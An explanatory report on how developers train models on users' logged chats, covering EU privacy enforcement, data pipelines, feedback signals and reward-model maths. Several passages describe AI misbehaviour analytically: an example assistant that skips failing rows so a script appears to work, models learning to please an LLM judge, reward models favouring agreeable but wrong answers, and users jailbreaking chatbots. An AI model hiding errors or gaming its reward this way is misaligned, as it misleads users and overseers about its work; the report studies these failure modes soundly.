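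The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete by then, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge rejected that distinction and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision when Ireland recognised the base. Otherwise, a court would have to examine the nature of each violation to find out which regulator was competent. Regulators in other countries had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

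The court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining questions, including the legal basis for training. The Garante could still appeal when the Cross-Border Data Forum discussed the ruling in *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* shows no later step, though it may be incomplete.

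The annulment of OpenAI's fine removed what the Cross-Border Data Forum calls the only final enforcement decision of its kind in Europe. The judgment left open whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training on its users' chats, so other developers can't treat it as approval of the practice. Regulators also can't use the annulled fine as a precedent against such training.

### What regulators can order after unlawful training

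According to the European Data Protection Board, regulators can do more than fine a developer that trains on chats without a legal basis. They can temporarily restrict the use of the data or order the company to erase the part it used unlawfully. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. They should consider how serious the violation was, how much personal data it involved, and whether a remedy such as retraining would be feasible. If the only problem were a chat that mentioned a client's illness, an order to delete that chat would be much easier to justify than an order to delete the model.

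National law can add limits. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars the use of personal data processed in breach of data protection rules.

The law is less clear about what should happen to a model that has already learned from the data. OpenAI told the Garante that it handles deletion requests by keeping the information out of ChatGPT's answers and filtering it out of future training. Neither step removes the information from the existing weights, which is technically difficult to do. OpenAI also argued that data lose their material form once it has broken them into tokens for training. The EDPB is more cautious, because a model's weights can retain personal information that someone may be able to extract.

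If the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of a model is insignificant, the EDPB considers the model anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. A developer that trained such a model unlawfully could then still run it lawfully, although regulators could penalise the training. The EDPB says a company must support a claim of anonymity with evidence, including tests of whether attackers can recover the training data.

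The EDPB expects a company that buys a model from another developer to check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. The provider of an AI system that the AI Act classes as high-risk must declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. Regulators may take that declaration into account, but it doesn't prove that the training was lawful.

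## How does a logged conversation become training data?

A developer has to process logged conversations before a model can learn from them. It checks which ones are eligible for training, takes a sample, and removes personal details, duplicates and unsafe content. It then scores the remaining conversations, has people review some of them, attaches labels and decides what to use each one for. The order varies, and some companies skip steps.

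Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has explained in several engineering articles how it trains the models behind Sidekick, its assistant for merchants. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) does the same for NVInfo, an assistant that NVIDIA built for its own staff. The developers of the largest chatbots publish much less about how they train their models.

An invented debugging chat shows what each step does. A programmer at a charity has a script that emails receipts to donors, and it crashes because it can't find a column named "email". She pastes the error message, the code and a few rows from her two donor lists into a coding assistant. The assistant changes the script to skip any row that causes an error. The script now runs, but she notices that 40 of the 300 donors got no receipt. When she complains, the assistant finds that one list spells the column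 "E-mail". It corrects the name, and the missing receipts go out.

### Eligibility and sampling

The eligibility check removes chats that can't be used for training because of the account type, the user's settings or the law. If the charity pays for a business plan, the check usually removes the programmer's chat. A fault in the check could let in a chat that someone had refused to share. Even when the check works correctly, it changes the mix of chats, because it removes most of the work that people do on company accounts.

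Chats that a user has rated can still be used for training after the user opts out. This is true of ChatGPT and Gemini, and also of Claude, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Training Data Use and Opt-Out Exceptions*, a third party's reading of Anthropic's terms. The training data from people who opt out therefore consists mostly of chats they felt strongly enough to rate.

Next, the developer samples from the eligible chats. Shopify recommends choosing some at random, since hand-picked examples cover only the problems a team already knows about. For Flow, its tool for automating shop tasks, Shopify also looks for successful conversations, meaning those after which the merchant switched on the automation Sidekick had written. Every week, it adds the ones with high scores to the training data.

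A model trained only on successful conversations may not learn to refuse requests it can't fulfill. Shopify discovered this with a model that turns plain-English requests into lists of customers. The training data held tens of thousands of logged requests, all of them successful, so it contained no refusals. When a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the model wrote a search that found nobody. Shopify doesn't store people's occupations, but the merchant could easily conclude that no doctors shopped there.

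Training without logged conversations can be worse than training with them. Before its Flow assistant had any users, Shopify took automations merchants had built by hand and had a model invent requests that might have led to them. A model trained on these examples matched existing models on Shopify's tests. But when Shopify gave it 1% of real traffic, merchants switched on its automations 35% less often than those of the existing assistant. The merchants were asking for things the invented requests didn't cover, such as changes to an automation they already had.

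### Personal details, duplicates and unsafe content

Before training on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI separates them from users' accounts and filters out identifying information. The account link is easy to remove because it sits in its own field, but names and addresses can appear anywhere in the text. In the help page *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information*, the writing-software company QuillBot says it automatically replaces certain sensitive fields but acknowledges that other personal information may remain.

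In the programmer's chat, a filter should replace the donors' names and addresses. Any it misses may end up in the training data. A filter that masks too much may also hide the column heading "E-mail", and then the example no longer shows why the script failed. Privacy rules can also limit what a developer stores. At NVIDIA, company policy restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which made it harder for Shukla and colleagues to analyse what had gone wrong.

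Removing duplicates keeps a few common questions from dominating the training data. But a crude similarity test can merge questions that need different answers. NVInfo should answer questions about vacation days from the company's policies and questions about public holidays from a calendar, although the two are often worded similarly. Thousands of programmers may paste the same error message for different reasons, and a filter that keeps only one of their chats discards the other causes.

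Filters for unsafe content detect material that a model shouldn't learn to produce. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules, comparison with digital fingerprints of known files, and classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories. A keyword rule can discard a harmless chat about "killing" a process, the programmer's term for stopping a program. A developer that discards every dangerous request also loses examples that could teach the model to decline them.

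### Scoring by another model

People can't read millions of chats, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Shopify starts with a written rubric that covers completeness, execution, response quality and safety, and describes what each score means. Two product experts then mark the same 25 random conversations without seeing each other's scores. Shopify measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

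κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each pass 20 of the 25 chats and agree on 19. That is 76% agreement, but two people who each passed 80% of chats at random would agree 68% of the time, so κ is only (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Shopify takes a value around 0.2 as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. It doesn't expect the judge to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

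Shopify then adjusts the judge's instructions until its scores match the human experts'. It also checks whether the judge would have picked the winners of past A/B tests, and makes the assistant worse in one respect to see whether the corresponding score drops.

These checks matter because an untested judge can be badly wrong. NVInfo has a router, a model that sends each question to one of seven specialised sources. Shukla and colleagues used a judge to find questions the router had sent to the wrong source. The judge flagged 140 questions, of which only 32 were real errors. They write that it detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%", but 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms.

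A judge's scores can also go unused. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge graded each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, but these grades did not affect whether the conversation passed overall. It failed only if there was a technical fault or a broken fixed rule. The title refers to the share of problems that this pass-fail check caught in a set of generated conversations. Under this check, the programmer's chat could pass even if it had ended with 40 donors missing, because the script no longer crashed.

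### Human review

Google has human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats. They judge whether an answer was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve its models. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to an outside company.

The reviewer still sees what the user typed. Google tells people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. QuillBot has its annotators delete any example in which they find personal information, so it evidently expects its automatic filter to miss some. If the filter misses a donor's name in the programmer's chat, a reviewer may read it.

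Google's three-year limit for keeping reviewed chats also applies to related data, such as the language, the type of device and location information.

Google's privacy pages list the faults reviewers look for, but not the detailed instructions for judging them. Shopify gives its reviewers the same rubric as the judge and asks them to explain every score so it can use the explanations to improve the judge. Even careful reviewers can make mistakes when they lack context. For example, someone who can't run the charity's script may prefer the assistant's first answer, which is shorter and does stop the crash.

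Reading conversations is also slow. Shukla and colleagues read 250 complaints by hand and found 10 in which NVInfo had misinterpreted the question. They concluded that manual review wouldn't work on a larger scale. Developers therefore tend to let software choose what people read. Shopify, for example, sends its annotators the failed conversations that other models couldn't repair. This selection misses bad answers that the judge scored highly, which is another reason to have people check some chats at random.

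### Labelling

A label is the judgement attached to an example, such as a score, a category or the correct answer. To teach its customer-list model to refuse, Shopify had the data-labelling company Toloka prepare about 600 ordinary requests and 602 that the model should refuse. Adding them to the logged requests helped little, because some requests appeared in both sets with opposite labels.

Shopify then had four leading AI models check the labels, and changed a label only if all four agreed on both the verdict and the reasons. The new model's pass rate was 79.8%, compared with 76.2% when the two sets were simply merged. In a manual check, the model's refusal accuracy was 86.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.6%. Requiring unanimity discards many difficult cases, which Shopify accepted in order to get fewer wrong labels. Unanimity doesn't help when all four models share a mistake, and Shopify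 warns that they inherit any errors in the human examples used to calibrate them.

Differences in formatting can make even well-labelled conversations less useful for training. Shopify reported that the Flow model was less accurate when a tool had a longer name in the training examples than in the live product, and when the tools were listed in a different order. So if a developer stores the programmer's chat in a tidier form than the assistant will see in use, the model may learn less from it.

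### Five uses of one chat

The developer also has to decide what the chat is for. The programmer's conversation could serve at least five purposes:

| Use | What the developer takes from the chat | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to answer afresh | Her first message; the current model writes new answers and a reward signal scores them | The reward signal favours any answer that stops the crash, even if it skips donors |
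| An answer to imitate | Her first message, paired with the corrected column name | The developer pairs it with the assistant's first answer, and the model learns to hide errors |
| A preference or reward label | A mark that correcting the column is better than skipping rows | The assistant corrected the column only after her complaint, so the two answers had different information behind them |
| A test case | Two lists of invented donors, and a check that all 300 receipts go out | A near-copy of the chat is also in the training data, so the test overstates the model's ability |
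| An example for a safety classifier | Her request to send hundreds of emails, labelled harmless | A reviewer labels it as spam, and the classifier starts blocking legitimate mailings |

A developer can use the same chat as a prompt and as an answer to imitate, but should keep any chat that serves as a test case out of training. Training a safety classifier on chats doesn't change the assistant's weights, though it may change which requests reach the assistant. Google lists updating its safety classifiers among its reasons for processing Gemini data.

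*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a sales agent trained on 1.65 million examples of what a seller said next and 190,000 preference pairs. Another 34,000 examples were used to teach it limits, such as not offering discounts that the shop's policy doesn't allow. Each preference pair compares two things a seller said at similar points in different conversations. The preferred one came before some progress, such as a booking, and the other came before the buyer stalled or left. Matching the conversations reduces the problem of unequal information, but it can't rule out that the buyer left for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call.

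OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests that use conversations representative of hard examples from real use. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models weren't yet handling them well, so it warns that the error rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

### From failures to fixes at Shopify and NVIDIA

Shopify tries to turn failed conversations into good examples automatically for a Sidekick model that answers merchants' questions about their shops, such as which products are almost out of stock. As Shopify describes the process, several strong models first criticise a low-scoring conversation, and another combines their criticisms into one instruction. Shopify inserts this instruction before the user's message and replays the conversation from there. If the judge gives the repaired version a good score, it becomes training data. If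 not, the conversation goes to a human annotator.

The model first learns to imitate the repaired conversations, including the reasoning in them. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge's scores as the reward. Shopify repeats this every day and keeps older examples in the training data so that the model doesn't forget them. *Model Optimization Flywheel*, a conference talk by McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun, adds that Shopify also trains on conversations from A/B tests and on simulated ones.

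Shopify reports that the resulting model is better than the large general-purpose model it started with, and estimates that serving the new model could cost about $1 million a year instead of $27 million. The saving is plausible, since the new model is much smaller. The claim about quality is harder to assess, because the judge that measures quality also supplies the reward in training. A model can learn to produce whatever a particular judge scores highly, so a comparison based on merchants' behaviour would be more convincing.

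NVIDIA's project was much smaller. In three months, Shukla and colleagues collected 1,224 ratings of NVInfo, 729 of them positive and 495 negative. The assistant handled about 2,000 different questions a week, so users rated roughly one in 20. The researchers looked for two kinds of error among the complaints:

- **Wrong source:** they counted 26 cases, or about 5% of complaints, in which the router had chosen the wrong source. Elsewhere the paper gives 32.
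- **Wrong interpretation:** NVInfo rewrites questions before searching, and it had turned the "RESS planning team" (Real Estate and Site Services) into the "Resource Planning team". The paper puts such errors at 3.2% of complaints, although 10 in 250 is 4%.

To fix the router, they combined the 32 corrected cases with 729 others and removed duplicates, which left 685. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 60% of these and tested it on the rest. It chose the right source 96% of the time, the same as the 70-billion-weight model it replaced, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

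The number of positive ratings was also 729, so the researchers apparently treated a thumbs-up as proof that the old router had chosen correctly. If so, the old router was right by definition on 729 of the 761 examples, or 96%. The new model had learned to copy the old router's choices, and the test couldn't reveal errors that users hadn't noticed.

For the rewriting errors, the researchers chose four of the ten real examples and had a large model generate 5,000 more like them. A small model trained on most of these got 77.5% of the rest right, compared with 73.8% for the larger model it replaced, and was 0.8 seconds faster. Since the test questions came from the same generated set, the result is weak evidence of how well the small model handles the questions employees really ask.

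The two fixes together saved about one second on answers that took NVInfo around 12 seconds. The paper attributes only 8.5% of complaints to the two errors they addressed, and suggests working next on how the system finds and ranks documents and writes its answers. It reports how the fixes affected accuracy and speed, but not whether employees gave fewer negative ratings afterwards.

### What system cards disclose about user data

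A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't mention users' chats in its section on training data. It refers only to "diverse datasets" and to filtering that reduces personal information.

In the training-data summary that EU law requires, OpenAI confirms that it trained Astra on data from users of its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The data include text, images, audio and video. OpenAI answers "no" to whether it used interactions with Astra itself, probably because the summary dates from the day before Astra's release.

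Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers "yes" to both questions but lists only text. The user data can include chats and coding sessions that people allowed Anthropic to use or sent as feedback. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' work with models it hasn't released. AIAL's assessment, *Claude Opus 5*, criticizes the summary for not listing the services the user data came from.

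Anthropic describes its use of user data differently from model to model. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists "user data" among the sources for Claude Opus 5.5, without further detail. For Haiku 5.5, it specifies data from feedback and bug reports, as well as data that users explicitly permitted it to use. For Sonnet 5.5, it says the training mix "may" include such data. The list of sources that opens the Fable 5 system card doesn't include user data. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic trained these models differently or only described them differently.

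Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists data from users of Google's products and users' interactions with the model as sources of training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the same family of models, names chats with Gemini Apps. Neither description ranks the sources by size. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gave Google zero points on a question about its five largest sources of usage data.

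The three EU summaries don't give the number of conversations the developers used or their share of the training data. OpenAI gives the total amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens. Even a single percentage could mislead, because InstructGPT's behaviour changed greatly after training on a few tens of thousands of prompts, which would be a tiny fraction of the text in a modern model's training data. To judge how much users' chats shape a model, outsiders would need to know the amounts for each stage of training and whether the chats served as prompts, answers to imitate or reward labels.

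## What do users' reactions say about an answer?

A developer that wants to use chats as reward labels has to decide which answers were good. Users' reactions are the easiest evidence to collect, because people react anyway. But a reaction only shows what someone thought of an answer, and that person may be wrong. The programmer would have been happy with the assistant's first fix if she hadn't noticed the missing receipts.

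### Seven kinds of reaction

Deliberate ratings and choices are called explicit feedback, while implicit feedback is satisfaction that a developer infers from behaviour. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found even fewer ratings in the logs of a Chinese assistant. The 40,000 sessions it examined contained 65 dislikes, but 10,337 cases in which a user repeated a request and 4,773 in which a user rephrased one. The paper points out that clicking a rating button does almost nothing to help the user finish the task.

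| Reaction | What it measures | How often it occurs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A deliberate verdict on one answer | 0.6% of exchanges at Google | The few people who rate may differ from the rest |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer looks better on reading | When the developer asks | Both answers may be wrong |
| Follow-up message | Whether the user wanted something more or different | Clear praise or annoyance in about 8% of exchanges at Google | A new request can look like a complaint |
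| Copying, sharing or keeping output | That the user had some use for it | Far more often than ratings in the Chinese assistant | People copy code before they test it, and may share an answer to mock it |
| Edits | Which parts the user changed | Visible only if the user edits inside the product | The user may have changed their mind |
| Abandonment | That the user stopped | At some point in every conversation | Satisfied users leave too |
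| Return visits | Whether the user still finds the product worthwhile | Days or weeks later | Many things besides one answer affect them |

A side-by-side choice can separate two answers that both seem acceptable. When Hong and colleagues scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 4, 60% of the 30 pairs they checked were tied. But people normally see one answer at a time, so their choices in a comparison may not match their reactions in ordinary use.

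Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the tone of each message that followed an answer. It labelled about 7% of all exchanges negative and 1% positive, and agreed with human readers on 75% of a sample. At first it often wrongly classified pasted error messages as annoyance, so the researchers had to separate the programmers' own words from the pasted text.

Many dissatisfied users don't write a useful complaint. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that explaining why an answer is wrong "is hard", and some users start a new chat instead of correcting the assistant. The log then contains both chats, with nothing to link them.

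Behaviour without words is even harder to interpret. The share of suggestions that programmers accept is a useful measure for autocompletion, but Nam and colleagues note that people who chat with an assistant often have nothing to accept. Hong and colleagues treat a very quick reply to a long answer as a sign that the user only skimmed it, though someone who found what they needed in the first line would also reply quickly. When a user leaves after a complaint, the reason is clearer. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem.

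Return visits reflect a user's experience over a longer period, but a developer can't tell from them which answer was at fault. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of each programmer's messages over four weeks with whether that person used the assistant in the next four weeks, and found a correlation of only 0.15.

### Feedback in ordinary chats

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched for comments that users make on answers without any prompting. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers started with 300 conversations and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback, spread over 77 conversations:

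- The user repeated or rephrased the request (37 cases).
- The user asked for clarification or a missing detail (24).
- The user pointed out an error and explained how to fix it (18).
- The user pointed out an error without explaining it (13).
- The user praised or thanked the model (9).

Complaints and requests for more outnumbered praise by ten to one. The researchers don't find this surprising, since a correction may get the user a better answer and thanking the model won't. A developer who reads only these messages will see many more failures than successes, even if most users are satisfied.

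The researchers then had an open model, Mixtral, search the whole collection for feedback. It extracted about 174,000 pieces, with roughly 15 negative ones for every positive one. Many of these must be mistakes, because in the conversations the researcher had read, only 58 of the 134 passages Mixtral marked as feedback were correct. It also missed 43 of the 101 real cases.

Even so, this noisy data was useful for training. The researchers trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised, and a human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had never been trained to chat, so almost any conversations might have helped. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model beat its original 78% of the time when trained on praised answers, and 75% of the time when trained on random chats. Most of the gain therefore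 seems to have come from training on any chats, and only a little from selecting the praised answers. Adding answers that users had criticised, as examples to avoid, raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

A developer can also learn from a complaint what a better answer would contain. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether that information improves a model, using the LMSYS collection and another called WildChat. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, so it contains many short tests and poorly defined tasks. WildChat comes from a chatbot that was free to people who shared their logs, and its conversations are longer and closer to everyday use.

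Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations to find out when feedback occurs. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 from WildChat, and feedback made up more than half of later messages. It became more common as LMSYS conversations went on, but was spread more evenly in WildChat. The LMSYS figures overstate how common feedback is, because the researchers reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found some. The WildChat sample was random but very small.

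This feedback was hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini checked every message in a conversation, it correctly judged whether the message contained feedback only 42% of the time. About two-thirds of the messages did, so always answering "yes" would have been more accurate.

Praise was an unreliable sign of quality. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from people who were trying to make a model break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as before praise, so most complaints had another cause.

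Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. For example, a user might ask for a chart and then have to ask for a label on the vertical axis. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most models in the logs, write a new answer to the original request, given either the request alone or the request with the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to respond to the original requests with the new answers. As a control, they also trained the models on new answers to random requests.

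The researchers tested the models on MTBench, a set of 80 two-part questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are on average more than five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers. The models trained on WildChat scored as follows:

| Training examples | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
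| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to those requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using complaints gave both models their best MTBench score. On WildBench, it was the worst of the three kinds of training, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before the training. The results with LMSYS data were similar, except that using complaints didn't help Mistral on MTBench either. Much of the improvement over the original models came simply from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

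Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on failed answers may help with MTBench's easier questions but not with WildBench's much harder ones. Alternatively, WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

They didn't test the explanations separately, but another of their results fits the second one. They used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer to WildChat requests. The answer based on the complaint won only 9% of the time when the model scored both against the original request alone, but 44% of the time when the complaint was included. The complaint-based answers evidently contained things the user hadn't originally asked for. One user wanted a label on the axis, but a model trained on many such examples may add unwanted details to other people's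 charts.

Liu and colleagues also tried a method that ignores the content of complaints and just makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. This didn't solve the problem. When they used it with LMSYS data, Vicuna's MTBench score stayed at 6.09 and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

### Signals that made a chatbot worse

Pang and colleagues compared several implicit signals in the BlenderBot logs, including whether the user replied, how long the reply was, and whether it sounded positive or joyful. For each signal, their ranking model picked the chatbot reply most likely to produce it. Crowdworkers then compared up to 200 of these replies with those of the ordinary chatbot, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour.

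Picking replies that would keep the user talking made the chatbot worse. The crowdworkers liked the new replies no better than the old ones. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones rose from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to answer a provocative message.

The signal that did best with the crowdworkers was a user reply of at least 20 words. Model responses chosen by this signal won 43% of comparisons and lost 31%, but 12.5% of them were unfriendly. A word count doesn't show whether a user wrote a long message out of interest or anger.

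Joyful user replies of at least five words were a better signal. Chatbot responses chosen to produce such replies won 36.5% of comparisons and lost 27%, and only 8.5% were controversial and 6% unfriendly. But a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice.

### Who reacts, and what they can judge

Users who react to answers aren't a random sample. The ratings at Google came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, and much of the praise in LMSYS came from people trying to get around safety rules. Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people won't correct this bias.

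The mix of people who rate answers can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Among chats that users had rated, these became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people had started to give feedback.

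Users also can't judge outcomes they can't see. Nam and colleagues warn that someone may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. When Hong and colleagues sorted 1,000 answers with negative feedback by apparent cause, 34% were too wordy or repetitive and 11% contained factual errors. Wordiness and repetition are much easier to notice than factual errors, though they may also have been more common.

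Finally, an answer that pleases someone now may not benefit them later. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate set of 1.5 million conversations, they found users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have missed that regret. The high ratings don't prove harm, since the study mostly measured the potential for it, and some people may want an assistant to decide for them.

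### How ratings can rank the worse style first

Suppose a developer is choosing between two styles for a chatbot that answers tax questions. Users often say what they believe the rule is. In one style, the chatbot tends to correct them, and its answers are right 80% of the time and liked by 70% of users. In the other, it tends to agree, and its answers are right 60% of the time and liked by 90%. The developer tries each style on 1,000 questions and, to keep things simple, everyone gives a rating. The likes might be distributed like this:

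| Style | Right answers | Likes for right answers | Likes for wrong answers | All likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 800 | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Agrees with the user | 600 | 570 | 330 | 900 |

The agreeable style wins 900 to 700 on ratings, although it gives 200 more wrong answers. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

The users in this example like right answers more often than wrong ones, both within each style and overall (84% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones). They also like being agreed with, and this affects their ratings more than accuracy does. A developer who checked whether likes go with accuracy would find that they do, and might then use likes to choose between the styles without noticing the effect of agreement.

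The developer could combine the two measures. If accuracy has weight w and likes have weight 1 − w, the scores are:

Correcting: 0.8w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 + 0.1w

Agreeing: 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.3w

The two are equal when w is 0.5, so the more accurate style scores higher only if accuracy gets more than half the weight. To use this formula, the developer also needs a way to measure accuracy that doesn't depend on users' reactions, such as having a tax expert check a sample of the answers.

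## How do reactions change the model's weights?

Training changes a model's weights to improve its score on an objective, a formula that rates how well the model does on a set of examples. A program works out which way to move each weight to improve the score, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this with the next examples. Developers can put users' reactions into that formula in four main ways.

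In the formulas, x is the prompt together with the conversation before it, and y is an answer. The model in training writes y in reply to x with probability π(y | x), and the old model, from before this round of training, does so with probability π₀(y | x). A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. All logarithms are natural.

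### Imitating accepted answers

The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning on answers that users seem to have accepted. Training minimises a loss, averaged over the examples:

loss = −log π(y | x)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to write y, and it grows as y becomes less likely. In the programmer's chat about donor receipts, y would be the script with the corrected column name.

To use a complaint in this formula, someone must first turn it into a better answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had a model do this. Paid annotators described the main fault in each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions based on each comment and picked the best, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce it. Only a capable model could revise reliably enough. In a preliminary test of removing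 specified offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got 38.5% of the sentences exactly right, and the next largest got 8.2%.

Imitation also copies whatever else is in the answers. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given to real users. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. This was a harsh test of imitation because the researchers hadn't selected answers that users liked. Still, it shows that a newer model can get worse by copying older ones.

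### Fitting a reward model to choices

When users choose between two answers, a developer can train a reward model to predict their choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for two answers, a and b, to the same prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The predicted chance that a user prefers a is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if a scores 1 point higher, and 95% if a scores 3 points higher.

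Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score for an answer. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below, so choices that contradict the scores have more influence on the next update.

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The reward model can learn that users prefer one answer without learning whether either is good. It also can't distinguish disagreement from error. If 27% of users choose b, the fitted gap is 1 whether they clicked carelessly or wanted something different from the rest.

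### Raising the reward without drifting too far

So far only the reward model has changed. To change the chatbot, the developer uses reinforcement learning to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over answers that the model in training writes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over those same answers. It is zero when the new model behaves exactly like the old one and grows as they diverge. The developer sets β, a positive number that determines how strongly the divergence is penalized. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that without this penalty, a model might raise the reward at the expense of other qualities, such as correct grammar.

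*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the model that maximises this objective exactly:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the old model is equally likely to write either of two answers, a and b, and never writes anything else. The reward model gives a 1 point and b none, and β is 0.5. The odds of a against b are then:

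1 × e^(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4 to 1

The best model under this objective writes *a* about 88% of the time, not every time, because of the penalty. At 50%, the objective is worth 0.5. At 88%, the average reward is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.16, which leaves 0.72. At 100%, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.35, which leaves only 0.65.

The odds after training also depend on how often the old model wrote each answer. If it had written b ten times as often as a, the odds of a over b would be e²/10, or about 0.74 to 1, so the new model would still write b, the worse answer, more often than a.

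A smaller β makes the model follow the reward more closely, even when the reward is wrong. Suppose a chatbot can give either a correct answer to a tax question or a wrong but agreeable one. The correct answer should score 0.1 higher, but the reward model, trained on users' likes, scores the wrong one 0.2 higher. The old model again gives each answer half the time.

| β | Better answer, when the reward model correctly puts it 1 point ahead | Wrong tax answer, when the reward model puts it 0.2 ahead |
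|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The reward model makes the same small mistake in every row. With β at 1, the mistake barely changes the chatbot's behaviour, but with β at 0.05, the chatbot nearly always gives the wrong answer. A large β limits the damage but also limits what the chatbot learns from correct rewards. These figures describe the exact optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

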